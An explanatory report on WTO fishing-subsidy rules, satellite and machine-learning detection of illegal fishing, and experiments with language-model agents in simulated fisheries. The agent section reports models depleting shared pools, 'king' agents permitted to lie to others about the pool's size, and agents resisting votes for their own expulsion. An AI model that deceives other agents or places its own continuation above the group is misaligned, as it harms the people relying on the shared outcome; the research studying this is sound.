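The six large subsidisers that have joined the WTO agreement provide about 63 per cent of the estimated total of fishing subsidies. WTO members that have not yet joined take almost 20 per cent of the world's sea catch, according to Trade β Blog's *Chair calls for WTO fish subsidy talks to be more concrete, detailed* (2026).

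### A real constraint or a narrow one

Supporters see the agreement as a new way to reduce overfishing. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Fisheries Subsidies Agreement* (2025) argues that it will curb payments that keep fishing businesses profitable. When it took effect, FAO's Manuel Barange called it "very positive" for fish stocks (FAO, 2025).

The rule on illegal fishing best supports this view. If a small coastal state properly establishes that a foreign trawler fished illegally in its waters, the government subsidising the trawler must stop doing so, whether or not it agrees with the finding. Few coastal states had that power over a large subsidiser before.

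South Centre's *Reeling Towards Termination* (2025), a brief from a research body for developing countries, argues that the agreement is too narrow. To get a deal in 2022, negotiators removed a draft article on subsidies that contribute to overcapacity and overfishing. The high-seas ban affects few boats because regional organisations already cover most high-seas fishing. The ban on subsidising fishing for overfished stocks also applies too late, since a government may subsidise heavy fishing until the stock is officially recognised as overfished. The Jakarta Post's *What the WTO's deal to curb fisheries subsidies means* (2025) adds that the agreement leaves fuel subsidies largely untouched.

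The example fishery supports the critics' argument. The subsidy shrinks its stock to 300,000 tonnes. If the coastal state calls a stock overfished only below 40 per cent of BMSY, Canada's limit for northern cod, the threshold is 200,000 tonnes and the whole subsidy stays legal.

Reporting has started slowly. Members had a year to describe how they were carrying out the agreement. By the committee's meeting on 29 October 2026, 28 members had submitted 78 notifications of various kinds (WTO's *Members review 34 notifications, share experiences at Fisheries Subsidies Committee* (2026)). Counting the European Union as one filer, because it files once for its 27 countries, fewer than a third of those expected to report had sent anything. Some members need help with reporting, and a fund has approved 43 grants worth about $5.1 million.

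### The talks on wider rules

A 2024 draft would have gone much further. Pew Charitable Trusts' *WTO Members Not Off the Hook on Limiting Fishing Subsidies* (2024) describes the draft's list of banned subsidies, including those for fuel and boat-building. Large subsidisers could have kept these subsidies by showing that they managed their stocks well. Countries with less than 0.8 per cent of the world's sea catch would have had more freedom.

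Many developing countries objected that the management test favoured rich governments, which can afford the surveys and paperwork. India says some rich countries spend as much as $76,000 per fisher while it spends $35 (India Business & Trade's *India to ratify WTO fisheries subsidy agreement*). It wants developing countries to have 25 years to adjust, permanent protection for small-scale fishers and stricter limits on distant-water fleets, according to Down To Earth's *WTO MC14*. Spending per fisher does not measure the effect on fish, because many small subsidies can also support too many boats. But the gap in spending helps explain why India's government would find it hard to accept equal treatment.

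In September 2025 the United States rejected the draft as a basis for talks. Ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 and agreed only to keep negotiating, with recommendations due at their next conference, probably in 2028. In Mongabay's *Talks to reduce funding for overfishing remain stalled at WTO meeting* (2026), Kristen Hopewell, who studies trade policy, called this "essentially just kicking the can down the road another two years." Indonesia put on record, in a conference document, its view that the 2022 agreement conflicts with the Law of the Sea, according to IISD's *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes*.

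Informal meetings resumed in the autumn under a new chair, Leslie Ramsammy of Guyana. SeafoodSource's *WTO talks to recommence as US, Indonesia, India oppose current fish subsidies* reported in September that the United States, Indonesia and India still opposed the draft. After the November meetings, Ramsammy expected subsidies for distant-water fishing to take up much of the formal negotiations in 2027.

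The 2022 agreement will end in September 2029 unless members adopt "comprehensive disciplines" by then or the WTO's General Council decides to keep it. The deadline was meant to force a wider deal, and it gives governments that value the existing bans a reason to compromise. South Centre points out that the clause does not require the new rules to be effective, so members could save the agreement by adopting weak ones. The council normally decides by consensus, so Indonesia, which has never joined the agreement, could block both the wider rules and an extension.

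## Satellite tracking and machine learning against illegal fishing, 2010s to 2026

The World Trade Organization's ban on subsidising illegal fishing depends on formal findings against boats, and officials usually need to know where a boat was to make one. They used to rely on patrols, logbooks and onboard observers, and hardly anyone outside government could check the results. Since the 2010s, researchers have been able to track much of the world's industrial fleet by satellite.

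### Two tracking signals

Governments and regional fisheries organisations run vessel monitoring systems (VMS), in which each licensed boat carries a transmitter that reports its position by satellite, typically every hour or two. Officials usually keep the data confidential. A boat fishing without a licence is unlikely to be on the system.

Ships broadcast public automatic identification system (AIS) signals to avoid collisions, and satellites can pick them up too. A ship under way sends its position, speed and course every 2 to 10 seconds, according to *Where did the vessels go?*, but the crew enter details such as its name and type by hand, so these can be wrong. The European Union made AIS compulsory for fishing boats over 15 metres in May 2014. Natale, Gibin and colleagues (2015) found in *Mapping Fishing Effort through AIS Data* that about three quarters of those boats were using it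 that year. Many other countries require it only on larger vessels.

A crew can switch AIS off or make it broadcast a false position. *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels* (Welch, Clavelle and colleagues, 2022) estimated that switching off hides up to 6 per cent of activity by fishing vessels that carry AIS. Switching off was most common near the edges of national waters, especially disputed ones, and near places where ships transfer catches at sea. But a gap in the signal is weak evidence of a crime. *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* attributes only 11 to 16 per cent of unseen activity there to deliberate switching off, and most of the rest to technical problems such as poor satellite coverage.

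### How a program recognises fishing

A trawler towing its net moves slowly and steadily, while a purse seiner circles a school. Natale's team identified fishing by Swedish boats from their speed alone and checked this against logbooks. Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit organisation that maps fishing from satellite data, used machine learning instead. Fisheries experts labelled each point on the tracks of a few hundred boats "fishing" or "not-fishing". A neural network, a program that adjusts itself until its answers match labelled examples, then learned to label new tracks.

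Kroodsma, Mayorga and colleagues (2018), in *Tracking the global footprint of fisheries*, applied this method to 22 billion AIS positions from 2012 to 2016. One neural network sorted ships into types with 95 per cent accuracy, and a second identified fishing with over 90 per cent accuracy. The team tracked more than 70,000 fishing vessels and divided the ocean into squares about 55 kilometres across. Squares with fishing in 2016 covered 55 per cent of the ocean. The figure would be 73 per cent if boats also fished everywhere that AIS coverage was poor.

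Holidays and official closures changed the amount of fishing far more than fuel prices did. When the price of marine diesel fell by more than half, the time boats spent at sea hardly changed. Kroodsma and colleagues estimate that a 10 per cent rise in the price would reduce fishing by only 0.6 per cent in the short run. Ending fuel subsidies might therefore do little to reduce fishing at first, although owners could scrap boats over several years.

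### Squid boats off North Korea

AIS cannot reveal a fleet that does not broadcast. Satellite radar can detect such ships in darkness and through cloud, because their metal strongly reflects its pulses. Optical satellites take sharper pictures but need daylight and clear skies. Other sensors detect the bright lamps that squid boats use at night.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Illuminating dark fishing fleets in North Korea*, combined four satellite technologies to search the waters between the Koreas, Japan and Russia. They found more than 900 vessels of Chinese origin fishing illegally in North Korean waters in 2017 and more than 700 in 2018. Some of these vessels occasionally broadcast AIS signals, which were traced to Chinese ports. Some pairs of trawlers showed up only on radar, and the small North Korean squid boats could be detected only by their lights.

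The fleet's estimated catch over the two years was more than 164,000 tonnes of squid, worth over $440 million, about as much as Japan and South Korea caught together. Both countries had restricted their own fishing because squid were declining, so their crews were leaving some squid for boats that neither government could control.

### Matching radar to the tracked fleet

Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, extended the radar search to most of the world's coastal waters, using images from 2017 to 2021. Their program looked for pixels much brighter than the sea around them:

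brightness > m + ns

The program flagged any pixel brighter than m + ns, where m and s are the average and standard deviation of the surrounding sea's brightness, and n is a threshold between 14 and 24, depending on the satellite and the period. With m at 10, s at 1 and n at 16, it flagged any pixel brighter than 26. A neural network then discarded false alarms and estimated each ship's length.

To find out which ships were broadcasting, the team compared the radar detections with 53 billion AIS positions. A ship might have last broadcast several minutes before the satellite passed, so the program calculated where it had probably gone and scored each possible match:

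score = p × D × L

p is the probability that the ship was at that spot, D is the chance that radar would detect it, and L measures how well its known length fits the radar estimate. Suppose a 40-metre trawler could match either of two detections. The nearer one has a p of 0.008 but looks far too long, so L is 0.1. The other has a p of 0.006 and an L of 0.9. If D is 0.8 for both, the scores are 0.00064 and 0.00432, and the program chooses the second. It classes detections without a good enough match as ships that are not publicly tracked.

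Another network classified each ship as fishing or non-fishing. It used the ship's estimated length and 11 maps of the surrounding area, including water depth, temperature and distance from port, but not the ship's picture. It was right for 90.5 per cent of test vessels. Those vessels all carried AIS, so accuracy may be lower for ships without it, and Paolo and colleagues expect some errors in places such as Southeast Asia where hardly any boats broadcast.

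"Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea", published in Nature in 2024, reported that 72 to 76 per cent of industrial fishing vessels at sea were not publicly tracked, compared with 21 to 30 per cent of other ships. AIS tracking data had suggested that Europe and Asia did similar amounts of fishing, but satellite radar images showed that 70 per cent of the fishing vessels were in Asia.

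These figures do not mean that three quarters of the fleet fishes illegally. Many boats have no legal duty to carry AIS, and their governments may track them through VMS. A boat may also broadcast properly but go unrecorded where satellite reception is poor or where a government restricts data from receivers on shore. But the radar misses most boats under 15 metres, and Paolo and colleagues think the true number of untracked industrial vessels is substantially higher. Newer imagery is starting to show smaller boats, and Global Fishing Watch's *Satellite imagery reveals small scale fishing activity and industrial encroachment* describes 1,000 previously undocumented small-boat anchorages around Africa.

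### Fishing inside protected areas

In July 2025, *Science* published two studies that used the same kind of radar data and seemed to disagree. *Little-to-no industrial fishing occurs in fully and highly protected marine areas* (Raynor, Orofino and colleagues, 2025) found an average of one fishing vessel per 20,000 square kilometres in areas that ban industrial fishing, a ninth of the density in unprotected national waters. *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing* (Seguin, Le Manach and colleagues, 2025) found industrial fishing in 47 per cent of coastal protected areas.

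The two studies differ mainly in the areas they covered. Raynor's radar sample had 455 strictly protected areas, while Seguin's had 6,021 of all kinds, according to Beckwith's *Two studies reveal global patterns of industrial fishing across marine protected areas*. Many protected areas allow some industrial fishing.

The two headline figures also measure different things. Seguin's team counted an area as fished if a vessel appeared there at any time in three years, whereas Raynor's averaged the number of vessels over all satellite passes. UC Santa Barbara's *Satellites show that strictly protected marine areas exclude industrial fishing* reports that 25 per cent of Raynor's 455 areas had no vessels in five years. About three quarters of these strict areas would therefore count as fished by Seguin's measure, even though they were nearly empty on most days.

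When Raynor's team included 183 more areas, the share where no vessels were detected rose to 42 per cent. UC Santa Barbara treats this as further support, but the evidence is weak because satellites had photographed the extra areas less often and so had fewer chances to detect vessels.

Neither study shows whether the bans keep boats out, because governments may have put strict protected areas where few boats would have fished anyway. Seguin and colleagues found that an area's size and remoteness predicted fishing better than its official category did. The University of Montpellier's *Most industrial fishing in marine protected areas goes unmonitored* suggests that governments chose such places to meet international targets more easily. Orofino, one of Raynor's co-authors, agrees that separating the two explanations will take further research.

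Both studies show that AIS is a poor guide to fishing in protected areas. It missed almost 90 per cent of the fishing vessels that radar found in the areas Raynor studied. In the strictest category of protected area in Seguin's study, 80 per cent of the vessels detected were untracked.

### Three trawlers in Gabon

In July 2026, Global Fishing Watch's analysts identified a group of trawlers inside Gabon's Grand Sud Reserve, where industrial trawling is illegal. Gabon's authorities and the conservation group Sea Shepherd sent a patrol, which boarded one trawler and chased and stopped two others before they could leave Gabonese waters. Inspectors found that none of the three had a valid licence or could produce vessel documents. L'Union's *Opération Albacor* reports that the trawlers flew the flag of Congo, and *Pêche illégale au large de Mayumba* (Ivembi, 2026) reports that the authorities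 seized 20 tonnes of catch.

The satellites helped in Gabon because a patrol boat was available and the government wanted to use it. Mexico had less success with the *Red Rooster III*, a boat that visited the waters around the Revillagigedo marine reserve for years and apparently switched off its AIS as it approached. Global Fishing Watch gave the reserve's managers a detailed history of the boat's movements, but notes that Mexico has never penalised it. The only known penalty is a $40,000 fine in California in 2018.

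Some evidence is available only to people who go aboard. A photograph in The Maritime Executive's *Canadian-Led Operation Reveals Scope of Illegal Fishing in North Pacific* shows a boarding team counting shark fins on a suspect vessel during the May 2026 operation.

Satellite detection does little to deter illegal fishing if patrols catch few of the boats spotted. Suppose an illegal trip earns an owner an extra $40,000, and being caught costs $500,000. If satellites spot 80 per cent of illegal trips and patrols catch 5 per cent of the boats spotted, the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.05 × $500,000, or $20,000, so the trip is still profitable. Perfect detection would raise the expected loss only to $25,000. With detection still at 80 per cent, catching 15 per cent of the boats spotted would raise it to $60,000, more than the owner gains from the trip. Satellite data can help patrols catch more boats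 by showing them where to go, as it did in Gabon.

In allAfrica's *Illegal Fishing Is Thriving in African Waters* (2026), the aerospace engineer Wanjiku Chebet Kanjumba describes a proposed system of 24 satellites for the seas off Somalia and Kenya. Their orbits would stay close to the Equator, so they would pass over the area about every 1.1 hours, compared with 3.4 hours for the same number in polar orbits. Kanjumba puts the cost at $347 million over five years. She concludes that "the watching is the easy part" and that enforcement is the limit. The article calls the system cheap next to annual losses of at least $11 billion from illegal fishing, but that figure covers all of Africa.

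Software may also speed up ocean monitoring. In September 2026, Global Fishing Watch (2026) announced a partnership with Ai2, an American research institute, to use AI agents for this work under human oversight.

### Have the boats changed what they do?

The clearest change in behaviour came after Kiribati closed the Phoenix Islands Protected Area to industrial fishing in January 2015. Kroodsma and colleagues found that fishing inside it nearly stopped, and that the average position of fishing in the region moved about 10 degrees of longitude within a month. Boats had fished there before the closure, so a lack of interest cannot explain the change. But the study used only AIS, so it would have missed any boats that stayed and switched it off. The boats that left continued to fish elsewhere, so the closure may have moved the catch without reducing it.

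Global Fishing Watch observed about half as many vessels off North Korea in the year after Park's study came out. Its account, *Illuminating dark fishing in North Korea*, implies that publicity helped, but North Korea's COVID-19 border closure could explain the whole decline. The country had already shut its borders when the study appeared in July 2020, and Paolo and colleagues found that untracked fishing off its west coast, which Park's study had not covered, fell by 85 per cent during the closure.

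The Nature Conservancy's *Strictly Protected Marine Areas Can Effectively Deter Most Industrial Fishing* argues that a higher chance of detection reduces the incentive to fish illegally. This is plausible, but testing it would require comparing similar waters before and after satellite monitoring began. The Gabon arrests show that monitoring can help catch particular boats, but they don't show that other crews have since stayed away.

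Indonesia, Peru, Chile and Costa Rica publish their vessel monitoring system (VMS) data, and in June 2026 fifteen governments promised to publish information about who owns fishing vessels and where they operate. Global Fishing Watch's *A New Course for Panama* (2026) calls Panama an emerging model of transparency after international criticism of how it oversaw its fleet. The group campaigns for such transparency, so its praise is not independent evidence that Panama's boats fish more legally.

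### Loyal crews and legal overfishing

A skipper who switches off AIS and enters a reserve may be obeying the owner. Tracking helps public officials detect the incursion, but it usually identifies the boat and not the person who gave the order. *Casting light on the workings of illegal fishing markets* notes that complex company structures often hide a vessel's real owners. If officials fine only the skipper, the owner can hire another.

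Tracking also reveals little about the catch. It could have exposed the Soviet whalers who hunted in prohibited waters, but not those who recorded one species as another.

Even perfect enforcement cannot save a fish stock if the legal catch limit is too high. The example stock in the table starts at 500,000 tonnes and grows by 100,000 tonnes in a year.

| Legal catch (tonnes) | Illegal catch (tonnes) | Change in the stock (tonnes) |
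|---|---|---|
| 130,000 | 20,000 | −50,000 |
| 130,000 | 0 | −30,000 |
| 90,000 | 20,000 | −10,000 |
| 90,000 | 0 | +10,000 |

Ending illegal fishing turns a decline into growth if the catch limit is 90,000 tonnes, but only slows the decline if the limit is 130,000. The governments that share north-east Atlantic mackerel announce quotas that together exceed the scientific advice, so the excess can be seen without satellites. A boat there can contribute to overfishing while keeping to its quota and leaving its AIS on.

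## AI agents in simulated fisheries, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, researchers have simulated fisheries in which every skipper on a shared stock is an AI agent. The standard experiment is GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Five agents, all running on the same large language model, fish a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish.

Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The simulation then reveals the catches, and the agents can talk about them. At the end of the month the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit:

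next month's fish = min(100, 2 × (fish − total catch))

The fishery collapses if the lake falls below 5 tons, and a run lasts at most twelve months. From a full lake, the agents can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If each takes 12, the lake holds 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, and it is empty in the third. Even if the agents together take only 52 tons in the first month and exactly 50 in each later month, the shortfall doubles every month and the lake is empty in the sixth.

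GPT-4o did best of the fifteen models tested in 2024, keeping the resource going for twelve months in 53 per cent of its runs. These runs covered the fishery and two equivalent games about a pasture and a polluted river. Claude 3 Opus succeeded in 47 per cent of its runs and GPT-4-turbo in 40 per cent, while most of the models never succeeded.

Much of this failure came from a lack of capability. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch without a group to talk to, even the best chose a sustainable one at most 30 per cent of the time. Models that were better at working out the sustainable limit also kept the resource alive for longer. Bargaining also helped, as the four best models overused the resource by 22 per cent more when they could not talk. When a newcomer told to care only about its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell from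 53 to 33 per cent.

A GovSim agent plays a fisher who keeps the catch. It has no principal apart from itself, so it can serve its own interests badly but cannot betray anyone. Most later experiments have the same limitation, so they provide more evidence about agents' capability than about their loyalty.

### How newer models do

Newer models often do better, but researchers have also tested them on different versions of the game. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four agents share a pool of $120 that doubles in the same way. When the agents had equal power, five of the six main models, including GPT-5 and o3, sustained the pool for twelve rounds in every run.

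GPT-4o also had a perfect record in this game, although it had failed in nearly half of its GovSim runs, so Borah's game is probably easier. It pays agents for what the group leaves as well as for what they take:

payoff = own catch/3 + remaining pool/4

An agent that takes an extra $3 gains $1 but loses 75 cents from its share of the remaining pool, so it nets only 25 cents in that round. A GovSim agent, by contrast, keeps the full value of every extra fish.

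Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, made the fishery harsher by requiring each agent to catch seven units a round or draw on its savings. An agent whose savings couldn't cover the shortfall dropped out permanently. Rehm tested eight recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. The full lake could supply 50 units a round and the five agents needed 35, but the fishery lasted all twelve rounds in only 72.5 per cent of runs. In 52.5 per cent of runs, it lasted and no agent starved.

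### Assistants that serve users

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, came closer to giving each agent a principal by simulating users who each choose an AI model and tell it what attitude to take. The model writes a strategy in plain words and then turns it into code, which plays 20 rounds without further instructions.

Three fairly cheap models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, wrote strategies for three games. For each game, each model wrote 512 strategies under "collective" instructions, which used words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial", and 512 under "selfish" ones. In one game, agents draw from a common pool, and each round an agent takes either a restrained share or twice as much. The pool refills if all agents take the restrained share, but if all take the double share from a full pool, they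 destroy it for good. The agents cannot talk to each other, and they learn only how many of the others showed restraint in the previous round.

The temptation to overfish grows with the size of the group. With four agents and a pool of 16 units, one agent that takes a double share gains 2 units and leaves 13.5 for the next round, which cuts everyone's next restrained share by about 16 per cent. With 64 agents and 256 units, the greedy agent still gains 2 units, but the next share falls by less than 1 per cent.

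Willis and colleagues ran groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 agents and measured welfare on a scale from the worst possible total payoff (0 per cent) to the best (100 per cent). In groups of four, Gemini's strategies did well in any mixture of collective and selfish strategies. In groups of 64, they reached only 50 per cent even when every agent had collective instructions. Claude's and GPT's collective strategies did well at every group size, but when most of the agents were selfish, larger groups did worse than smaller ones.

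In the common-pool game, when asked for strategies using the word "collective" itself, all three models wrote ones closer to their selfish strategies than to those they wrote for "altruistic", "benevolent" or "prosocial". A user who sincerely wanted restraint and used that word to ask for it might have got little.

In the last experiment, 512 users could copy one another. After each set of games, a user compared earnings with one other user, chosen at random, and copied that user's model and attitude with this probability:

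1/(1 + e^(−gap))

The gap is how much more the other user earned, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible difference. A gap of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of copying, compared with 50 per cent when both earned the same. The effect of this weak preference built up over 2,000 generations. The table shows which assistants the users of the common pool had by the end.

| Assistant | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
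|---|---|---|
| Claude, collective | 7% | 9% |
| Claude, selfish | 1% | 38% |
| Gemini, collective | 43% | 5% |
| Gemini, selfish | 41% | 14% |
| GPT, collective | 6% | 6% |
| GPT, selfish | 2% | 29% |
| **Welfare** | **91%** | **15%** |

Some small groups happened to consist entirely of users with collective assistants. Willis and colleagues think these groups probably earned enough for other users to copy them. A group of 64 very rarely consists only of such users, so selfish assistants took over and most of the possible welfare was lost. Welfare also collapsed in groups of that size in the other two games.

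Of these experiments, the one by Willis and colleagues most resembles a fleet of faithful skippers. The selfish assistants broadly did what their users asked, and the users ended up poor. But the users were simulated and cared only about earnings, and no regulator or agreement restrained them. The experiment also did not vary the assistants' loyalty, so it did not test whether less obedient assistants would have done better.

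### Scarcity and sophistication

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, argues that the effect of more sophisticated agents depends on the ratio of a resource's capacity to the number of agents. In the experiment, seven agents decided each round whether to use a resource that had room for one to six of them and overloaded if too many tried. The agents used very small models, such as GPT-2. Johnson made the groups more sophisticated by mixing different models, letting agents learn from their results and letting them form "tribes".

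The most sophisticated groups overloaded the resource more often than the simplest group did when there was room for fewer than about half the agents, but they almost never overloaded it when there was room for more than half. Groups of 11 and 15 agents had a similar crossover point.

The simplest group had a large advantage, however. Its agents decided at random whether to try for the resource, and Johnson set the odds to match the capacity. When there was room for two of the seven, each tried with a probability of 2/7. Such a group overloads the resource in about 32 per cent of rounds, and in about 36 per cent when there is room for five. The results under scarcity therefore compare sophisticated agents with simple ones that Johnson had already tuned to the right level of demand.

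Johnson also reports that some agents did very well while the system failed. When the resource had room for only one agent, it was overloaded in 91.5 per cent of rounds, yet some agents in the tribal groups won 84 per cent of the time. The scoring rule rewards an agent for staying away from an overloaded resource, so most of those wins must have come from holding back, unlike a skipper's profit from a big catch. The agents scored points for themselves and had no users, although Johnson has devices such as electric cars in mind. An overloaded charging station also works again in the next round, unlike an overfished stock, which stays small.

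In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) studied scarcity with a resource that runs down. Four copies of a model draw on a shared energy reserve that refills along the same logistic curve as a fish stock. Each agent acts for an electricity customer and has instructions to keep that customer supplied. The agents cannot communicate.

GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the reserve when demand was at or below its maximum sustainable yield, but drained it when demand was 20 per cent above that yield. On average, the reserve fell below its most productive level between rounds 5 and 7, and the supply to customers later worsened.

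Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated that purely self-interested customers would have preserved the reserve if they valued each round's supply at 95 per cent of the previous round's. The agents behaved more like Clark's impatient owner, although their instructions did not ask them to. Better planning would have served each customer's interest and saved the reserve, so the agents failed more from a lack of capability than from disloyalty.

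### Rules and kings

Rehm lets agents write their own rules for the fishery. An agent proposes a law as a short computer program, software tests it, and the group votes. This gives the agents a say in the rules, one of the conditions Ostrom found in lasting commons. An approved law applies automatically in every later round, so agents cannot simply ignore it.

When fish were plentiful, the share of groups that survived without anyone starving rose from 52.5 per cent to 75 per cent. This is promising but weak evidence, because the difference is no longer statistically significant once Rehm corrects for running six such tests.

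The rules hardly helped when the lake shrank until it could feed only four of the five agents. One group in 40 with rules survived without starvation, and no group without rules did. A group could have saved itself by expelling a member early, and agents often proposed this. But across all the standard games, only 1.6 per cent of proposals passed when voters could see who would be expelled. In a separate test, Rehm put versions of one expulsion law to a vote. The law won 8 per cent of votes when the ballot named the agent to be expelled, and 55 per cent when the ballot named nobody and the expulsion would happen later.

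Giving the group a reserve of 100 units at the start raised survival without starvation to 27.5 per cent, as did letting the models reason for longer. The agents had no outside principal and voted as group members who could themselves be expelled. Agents running on seven of the eight models were less willing to approve their own expulsion than someone else's.

Borah tested the effect of unequal power. A "boss" chooses after seeing what the other three agents have taken, but has the same limit. A "king" also chooses last and may take everything left. In the final version, the king can also lie to the others about the size of the pool. The table shows how often the pool lasted twelve rounds, with five runs in each cell.

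| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The kings acted only on their own behalf, and many made choices that were bad for themselves. If the others leave $60, a king can take it all, earn $20 and end the game. A king who takes nothing earns $15 and the pool returns to $120, so twelve such rounds would earn the king $180. The models could do this kind of calculation. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount every time in a written test, but with a king the pool lasted only one round.

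### Prompts that make the pool look shared

Piatti and colleagues added one sentence to each agent's memory, warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. With this addition, the resource lasted four months longer on average. They intended the sentence to prompt a moral question, "What if everybody does that?", but it also included the sustainable limit, so it improved the agents' knowledge of the stock as well as their reasons for restraint.

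In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave agents more general guidance. They prompted each agent to work out whether the group was drawing on the same resource and whether what one agent took was lost to the others, and then to divide the work. They tested this prompt on GovSim with a newer model, Qwen3.5-35B, and did not let the agents talk. The fishery survived for 99 per cent of the twelve months on average, up from 46.5 per cent with an ordinary reasoning prompt. The total catch rose from 226 tons to 550, close to the 600 the lake can sustain.

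The agents still had no users, but the prompt asked them to plan for the whole team, which partly shifted whom they served from the single fisher to the group.

Yuan and colleagues also prompted agents to predict what the others would do. They argue that an agent has a reason to fish first if it expects the others to fish heavily. In the fishery, one such prompt reduced survival to 29 per cent, but two others raised it to 63 and 81 per cent.

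Telling agents how they feel about one another has less reliable effects. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026), GovSim agents again fished on their own behalf. They generally preserved the fish better when their prompts described friendly relations rather than hostile ones. Compared with prompts that didn't mention relations, friendly prompts often helped Llama-3.3-70B, made little difference to GPT-4.1 and sometimes made other models do worse.

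In *Kant-Q* (2026), the principal was the whole group. The agents were simple programs that learned by trial and error, without language. When they learned separately from a reward based on the total catch, the lake's fish stock survived and they caught 113 tons each on average, but the shares were unequal. When they learned one rule for all, each caught 120 tons, the most that each of five users can sustainably catch in a year if they share equally.

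### Groups that take too little

AI agents can also leave a resource underused. Piatti and colleagues noticed that GPT-4-turbo sometimes argued for catch limits below what the lake could sustain. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari studied this with two simulated computer servers in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026). Sixteen agents each had one job to finish before a deadline. One server had failed and recovered, but a delayed report still listed it as unavailable.

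In one test, nine jobs remained for the last round. A server that had recovered could process six of them, and a second server could process two. When Claude Haiku 5.5 agents learned that another agent had used the recovered server successfully and knew that the recovery would last, all nine chose it. They finished six jobs and left the second server idle. All five models in the study, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, left some capacity unused after receiving such news.

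Each agent was told to finish its own job, and following that instruction faithfully did not require choosing the same server as the others. If the other eight agents chose the recovered server, the ninth had a two in three chance of finishing its job there and was certain to finish it on the other server. But agents with the same model and the same information tended to make the same choice. When Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a different number, without saying what it was for, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents spread out and finished more jobs.

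## Whether more loyal or more capable agents would have prevented collapse

Each step of the argument that more loyal agents would not have prevented overfishing is open to challenge. According to this argument, crews, managers and officials mostly did what their principals wanted, and those principals stood to lose when the stock collapsed. The fault would therefore lie in the principals' failure to agree to take less, and more devoted agents would have changed nothing.

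Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, give the argument a mathematical form. In a delegation game, each principal hands every decision to one agent, and the agents then play against each other. Control fails when an agent does not achieve what its principal wants. Cooperation fails when the agents do badly together. Either failure can come from conflicting aims or from a lack of ability. Their own example is two driverless cars that choose the same road and hold each other up, but fishing and whaling supply examples too:

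| | Conflicting aims | Lack of ability |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A crew delivers only the whales that raise its bonus | A government biologist overestimates the stock |
| Cooperation | Norway and the EU want the same mackerel | Whaling nations cannot check each other's catches |

Sourbut and colleagues prove that principals can do far worse than they could have, even if every agent shares its principal's aims and plays as well as it can against the others. For example, suppose two skippers can each hold back or fish hard. If both hold back, each owner earns 100. If only one fishes hard, his owner earns 101 and the other owner earns nothing. If both fish hard, each owner earns 1. Fishing hard earns a skipper's owner 1 more whatever the other skipper does, so two perfectly loyal and capable skippers both fish hard and earn their owners 1 each, while two skippers who held back out of laziness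 would have earned them 100 each.

### Agents who cheated

Economists have often described overfishing as a failure of loyalty, or a principal-agent problem. Such a problem arises when the principal and the agent want different things and the principal cannot see everything the agent knows or does. Vestergaard's *Principal-Agent Problems in Fisheries* surveys this work and describes a chain of imperfect control that runs from politicians through the ministry, the owner and the skipper to the crew.

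Clarke and Munro (1987), in *Coastal states, distant water fishing nations and extended jurisdiction*, claimed to be the first to apply principal-agent analysis to fisheries management. Coastal states had recently gained control of waters out to 200 nautical miles and could let foreign fleets in on their own terms. In the model, the coastal state is the principal and the foreign fleet is the agent, and the state taxes the fleet's catch or effort.

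Munro (1989), in *Coastal States and Distant-water Fishing Nation Relations*, compares a coastal state and a distant-water fleet to a landlord and a tenant farmer who share a crop. The state cannot control everything the fleet does, so its terms work as incentives rather than orders. It may be able to stop the fleet from catching too much, but it cannot make it catch more. A disobedient agent might therefore leave more fish in the sea than the principal wants.

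Vestergaard objects that Clarke and Munro do not pose a proper principal-agent problem, because they assume the state knows everything the fleet knows. In *Management of Fisheries in the EU*, Jensen and Vestergaard (2002) instead assume that the European Union does not know what fishing costs each boat, and they design a tax on fishing effort that gives member states no reason to misstate those costs.

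The same two economists also studied illegal landings. Checking every boat's catch would cost too much, so they proposed taxing all fishers according to the state of the stock. Suppose each owner in the example fleet of 200 pays $1,000 for every tonne by which the stock falls short of its target. An owner who secretly lands 100 tonnes then pays $100,000, which is what the fish were worth. But the other 199 owners also pay $100,000 each for fish they did not land, and they would pay for a bad year for young fish too.

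These models of illegal landings treat the regulator as the principal. A skipper who hides fish betrays the regulator, but he often does it for the boat's owner. *A corporate-crime perspective on fisheries* examines this case, where a firm that profits from illegal fishing has to pay its crew in a way that induces them to break the rules. If wages can adjust freely, it does not matter whether the law holds the firm or the crew liable. A crew facing an average of $10,000 in fines will want $10,000 more in pay, so the firm bears the cost either way.

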